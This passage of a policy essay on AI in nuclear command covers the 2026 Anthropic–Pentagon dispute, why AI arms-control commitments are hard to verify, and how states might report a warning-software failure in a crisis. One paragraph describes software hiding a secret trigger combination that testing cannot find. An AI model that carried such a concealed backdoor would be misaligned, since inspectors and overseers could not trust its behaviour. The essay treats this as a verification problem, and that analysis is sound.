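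The Pentagon argued that the government, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) quotes the department's spokesman as writing, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions. He also said that the Pentagon had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. According to SecurityWeek, Michael later argued that the military needed AI for missile defence, giving the example of having only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile.

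Amodei argued that current models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and cannot exercise the critical judgement of trained troops. He refused to drop the limits. President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology, and according to Getto, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered Claude removed from all military systems. Getto also writes that the military regarded human approval as an unacceptable delay, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's public statements.

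Neither side proposed letting AI decide on nuclear use. During the dispute, a senior defence official repeated that a human remains in the loop for all such decisions and said no policy to change this was under consideration. Michael's 90 seconds are a reason to automate interception, where a false alarm might waste an interceptor or, at worst, bring down an aircraft, but not retaliation, where a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

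The dispute also shows that a supplier's terms guarantee little, because a customer that dislikes one company's limits can buy from another. Pentagon officials said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work, and that xAI had also done so for classified systems. The Pentagon also argues, fairly, that company executives are not elected and should not set military policy. Kimball thinks they have a moral responsibility to help but "cannot be counted on".

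Under "all lawful purposes", the law sets the limits, so the bills in Congress matter more than any contract. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the Senate committee's proposed limits to the dispute. A law would answer the Pentagon's objection to private control and would apply to military use of any company's models.

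## How states could check compliance and handle an AI failure in a crisis

A government can test its own warning software and let cleared auditors inspect it, but a rival still has to decide whether to believe the results. Verification means collecting data to judge whether a state is keeping an agreement. It has worked best for things inspectors can count or measure.

### Why software is harder to check than missiles

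Satellites can photograph missile silos, submarines under construction and missile tests. If two weapons look alike, inspectors can tell them apart by measuring them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors used a detector to measure neutrons from the warheads without opening the missiles, and both sides agreed on what the readings meant.

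Fujimoto and Benz know of no equivalent measurement for an AI system. Interpretability research does not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive. Lin adds that satellites cannot see AI work, which happens indoors and mostly for civilian purposes. An inspector would have to view the code a computer was actually running, and a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose.

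Software is also easy to copy and change. Replacing a destroyed missile requires a factory, but a technician can reinstall a deleted program from a memory stick once the inspectors have left. An update after the inspection could make their findings out of date.

Running the program doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a program takes 40 yes-or-no inputs and behaves properly except when it receives one secret combination. An inspector who tested a thousand combinations per second would need about 35 years to try all 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. Reading the code might expose the trigger in rule-based software, but probably not in a trained network.

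Inspections could also help an enemy. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, describes a special unit that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff created in 1982–83. It explored how to jam Soviet communications networks and inject signals into them, as part of a wartime strategy against Soviet missile submarines. An inspector who learned how a warning model weights data from its sensors would have the kind of information such a unit needs. Governments may therefore have a good reason to refuse inspections, even if they are also hiding something.

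Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". His argument is convincing for limits on what software may do, but his conclusion is too broad, because a rival can partly check commitments about exercises, staff and buildings without seeing any code.

### What a rival could check

The table sorts some possible commitments by the access that a rival would need.

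| Commitment | Access needed | What the rival could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce exercises that involve AI | None | Whether forces move as announced | What the software did |
| Publish doctrine on AI in nuclear command | None | Whether visible forces fit the doctrine | Whether officers would follow it in a crisis |
| Keep enough people on duty in warning centres | A visit | How many people are there | Whether they question the software |
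| Keep launch and warning computers separate | A visit | Cables, radios and rooms | A concealed link, or one added later |
| Use only a tested version of a model | The working computers | Whether the file matches the tested one | Other models on other computers |
| Meet a standard for explanations | The model itself | Results of agreed tests | Behaviour on inputs that nobody tried |
| Never brief a leader with an unchecked AI summary | No realistic access is enough | Almost nothing | The briefing |
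| Have a person make the launch decision | No realistic access is enough | Almost nothing | How far the person relied on software |

The most important promises are the hardest to check. Even a site visit has limited value, because the host can staff every desk just for that day.

Relying on trust in arms control has failed badly before. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Fujimoto and Benz attribute the lack of verification to the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills and the civilian uses of most of the science. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify.

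However, a state that cheated on a biological weapons ban gained a weapon, while one that secretly skipped the checks on its own warning software would mainly endanger itself. It might still skip them to save money or time, but self-interest gives it a reason to keep the promise. It has no such reason to obey a ban on using AI to break into a rival's nuclear networks. Governments can therefore more safely trust each other's promises about their own safeguards than promises not to attack.

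### Technical proposals and classified networks

Fujimoto and Benz want states to agree on which parts of a military AI system inspectors may examine, such as its weights, code, training data or logs, and how to protect the secrets in them. They also propose tamper-resistant safeguards and a system for monitoring how much computing power each state uses for military AI. They want researchers to test the hypothesis that computing power closely tracks risk in military systems. If it does, a limit on computing power would give inspectors a quantity they could measure.

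Counting computing power would work better as a check on the largest language models, which need huge data centres, than on warning software. A network that sorts infrared images can be small enough to train on a few machines. A state could also train a model in a civilian data centre and then move it to a classified one.

A government could give its rival a cryptographic fingerprint of a certified model without revealing the model. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the code. The government could later use it to prove that a file was the certified model. But the rival would also need to know that this file was running on the warning computers, which would require access to the classified network.

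Nuclear inspectors have a related idea called an information barrier, a device that takes a secret measurement and displays only an agreed answer, such as whether a container holds plutonium. For software, a sealed computer could run agreed tests on a secret model and display only "pass" or "fail". The host state would worry that the computer might leak the model, and the inspectors would worry that the host had rigged it. Fujimoto and Benz call building a computing system that every participant trusts an "unprecedented technical and diplomatic challenge". The host could also submit one model for testing and use another.

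None of these methods can currently show a rival what is running on a working nuclear network. States could first try them on a jointly built test model that contains no secrets.

### Explainable to operators, opaque to rivals

A state can give its officers a faithful explanation of an alarm without revealing anything about the software to a rival. It should often keep these explanations secret, because one that shows an officer which sensor to check can also show an enemy which one to jam.

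Governments could still share quite a lot without revealing how to deceive their systems:

- **Definitions**, including what counts as an AI failure.
- **Test methods**, such as asking officers which sensors an alarm depends on. The officers' scores could stay secret.
- **Incident categories**, such as test data on a live screen, a misread natural object, a fault in the software that merges data, or suspected tampering.
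- **General design rules**. After 1980, for example, NORAD stopped using line-check messages that looked like attack reports, and any country could adopt that rule.

States should withhold model weights, alarm thresholds, training data and gaps in sensor coverage. Even the number of incidents in each category could help a rival, because a sudden rise might show that its jamming was working. They could exchange the categories first and the numbers much later, if at all.

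*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) recommends that the P5 describe their plans for managing AI risks in national reports to NPT meetings and share their methods for making systems reliable. It also proposes a central laboratory where countries would test their AI applications together for weaknesses. The reports are realistic, but joint testing of real warning software is not, because any weakness found in one country's software would be known to the other four nuclear powers.

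### Adding AI to the nuclear glossary

The P5 first published their joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2015. The second edition (P5, 2022) added 60 terms, including "tritium", "information barrier" and "two-person rule". None of the 60 concerns AI, early warning or command and control.

Adding AI terms to the glossary would be useful partly because it could prevent misunderstandings in translation. The Russian text uses the same word, *bezopasnost*, in its terms for nuclear safety and nuclear security, and adds "physical" to mark security. Russian and American officials discussing "AI safety" could take some time to notice that one of them meant protection against hackers.

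It would also be slow. The five governments agreed to start the second edition in January 2019 and finished in 2021, even though most of the terms were already settled. AI terms change faster, even among allies. The second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* added 13 terms and amended 24.

Unofficial experts could begin work that governments later take up. According to the National Academies, American and Chinese scientists compiled a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms, which led to the official P5 effort. The terminology reports by Brookings and Tsinghua could lead to a similar official effort for AI.

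The P5 glossary has no legal status and commits nobody to a position, so a government can accept a definition without worrying that it has accepted a limit. The glossary would not supply the definitions in international law that Russia says are missing, but it would make Russia's complaint harder to sustain.

### Doctrine, meetings and simulations

Publishing doctrine is easy, but rivals have to believe it. The United Kingdom told NPT members in 2025 that some other nuclear-weapon states' lack of transparency about their programmes threatened international security. The P5 do discuss doctrine among themselves, and a statement from China's period as chair, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), describes a "candid discussion".

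The European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) is more critical, describing these exchanges as largely static and limited to formal presentations. It suggests that each state explain how it understands another's doctrine and let the other correct any mistakes. The states could also work through a hypothetical crisis and describe in general terms how their doctrines would apply at each stage. For AI, each could explain, without mentioning any sensors, at which stage software assesses a warning, who sees the assessment first and what officers do if two sources disagree.

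Technical meetings would require more contact than the P5 have now. Countryman (2025), a former US assistant secretary of state, reports in *The Potential of the P5 Process* that senior-level meetings all but stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Officials two levels down continued to meet, but less often, and discussed only nuclear posture and risk reduction. Some participants found these talks more substantive than the senior ones. Countryman wanted nine or ten meetings a year, with AI as one topic. The European Leadership Network's commentary recommends adding technologists to the delegations and perhaps creating a working group on AI.

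In wider forums, the problem is attendance. Klare (2026) reports that the United States did not attend the United Nations' first exchange on military AI, held in Geneva in June 2026.

Joint simulations could test how people react to a rival's AI, which documents cannot do. Saltini describes a workshop where experts from all five countries took part in two tabletop exercises in which players believed that an adversary had put AI into its nuclear command system or was using AI-enhanced tools. These beliefs are worth studying because a rival will react to what it believes about the software, whether or not it is true. Serving officers might hide how they would behave, so retired officials could play first.

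### What the 1972 and 1989 agreements offer

Su and colleagues use the Soviet–American agreements on incidents at sea and dangerous military activities as models for rules on AI-equipped forces. These agreements are also useful precedents for handling failures. Under the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, the two navies exchanged information about collisions and other incidents through their naval attachés and met every year to review how the rules were working. Officers who had discussed dozens of minor incidents were better prepared for a serious one. An AI agreement could copy the annual meeting and the incident reports almost unchanged.

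The 1989 agreement is more relevant to nuclear command because one of the activities it restricts is interfering with the other side's command and control networks in a way that could injure people or damage equipment. That rule would probably not cover an intruder who only copied data, and it certainly would not cover a fault in a state's own warning software.

Neither agreement stops a government that wants a confrontation. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, in a dispute over Soviet territorial waters, although the 1972 agreement was in force. Both agreements also deal largely with conduct that the other side can detect, whereas a rival learns that a warning centre's software has failed only from the effects, such as bombers starting their engines, or because the state admits it.

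### A channel for reporting AI failures

The best existing channel connects the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in the United States and Russia. According to the European Leadership Network's commentary, people staff the centres around the clock, and the centres have never lost contact. The two countries have also had a leaders' hotline since 1963 and agreed on a link for cyber incidents in 2013. Most of the ten possible pairs among the five states have nothing comparable to the centres, and no channel connects all five.

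The network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* recommends testing hotlines regularly, creating them where none exist and adding AI incidents to the procedures for using them. Su and colleagues suggest hotlines for AI-related operations and consider them particularly relevant to India and Pakistan. AI-generated fakes and disinformation spread widely during those countries' conflict in May 2025, which is a good reason to have a hotline whose messages both sides can authenticate.

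### A warning system fails during a crisis

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in a military standoff. At 2:10 a.m., A's warning software reports six missiles from B. At 2:14, officers reject the report because a second sensor had a clear view and detected nothing. By then, A's bomber crews have started their engines as a precaution, as American crews did in June 1980. B detects the engine starts, and A has to explain them quickly.

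| What A's message should contain | Why B might doubt it | What would have helped beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The sender, the time and an authentication code | A hacker could have forged it | Codes that both sides test regularly |
| "Our software reported an attack by you, and we have judged the report false" | A may want an excuse for raising its alert level | Reports of small failures in calmer times |
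| Which forces moved | B may have seen other movements | An agreed list of movements to report |
| What A is doing to reverse this, and by when | A could reverse course again | Steps that B can observe |
| Whether the software is still in use | B cannot see the software | An earlier briefing on A's fallback procedures |
| What A does not know, including the cause | A may be preparing to blame B | An agreed phrase for "cause unknown, no accusation" |
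| What A asks of B, and when it will write again | The request may be a trick | Agreed steps for both sides |

A should not wait until it can explain the failure, since an investigation can take months, as it did after the November 1979 alarm. A neural network's failure could be even harder to explain. Fujimoto and Benz cite the researcher Chris Meserole, who expects a military AI accident that looks like aggression to be extremely hard to de-escalate. States usually settle such misunderstandings by presenting evidence until both sides accept an explanation. With AI, there may be no convincing explanation and no guarantee that the failure won't happen again.

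B's biggest problem is that a state planning a surprise attack might send the same message. Bayes' rule shows why actions would persuade B more than words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B thinks there is a 20% chance that A is preparing to attack. If an honest A and an attacking A would each send the message 90% of the time, receiving it leaves that chance at 20%. Suppose B also sees the bombers shut down and the crews leave. If an honest A would do this 90% of the time and an attacking A only 5%, the chance of attack falls to about 1.4%.

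The most useful preparation is therefore to agree on a few reassuring steps that the other side can observe and that would delay an attack. These steps must not leave A defenceless, or its commanders will refuse to take them. For example, A could send its bomber crews back to their quarters while keeping its submarines on patrol.

A also has to decide how much to tell B about the failure. If A reports that its warning system is down, B learns when a surprise attack would be most likely to succeed. A could instead report that people are now working from separate sensor displays, as long as this is true. If the software had been failing to detect threats, and A had no other way to detect an attack, A would probably say nothing.

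Reporting every fault would be a mistake too. If no forces had moved and B had noticed nothing, an immediate message about a false warning of nuclear attack could cause the alarm it was meant to prevent. A sensible rule would require an immediate message only when a failure had changed force posture in a way the other side might detect. States could report other failures at the annual meeting.

B also needs a rule requiring a person to read the message in full. Its own software might classify the running engines as preparation for an attack and the message as deception, and an automatic summary could easily drop the words "cause unknown".
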